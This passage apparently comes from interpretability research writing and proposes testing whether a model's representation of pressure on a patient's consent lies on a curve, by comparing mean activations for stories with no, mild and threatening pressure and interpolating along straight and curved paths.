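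The same idea could be tested on consent by writing stories with no pressure, mild pressure and outright threats, then checking whether the average activation for mild pressure lies on the straight line between the other two. In the quarter-circle example, it is off the line by about a fifth of the line's length. A gap could also come from a separate feature for hesitation or persuasion, which mild pressure would naturally involve. To check this, the researcher should move an activation from no pressure to threats, once along the straight line and once along the curve, and ask the model at each step how much pressure the patient is under. If the concept lies on a curve, the answers should pass smoothly through "some pressure" on the curved route but jump or become incoherent on the straight one.
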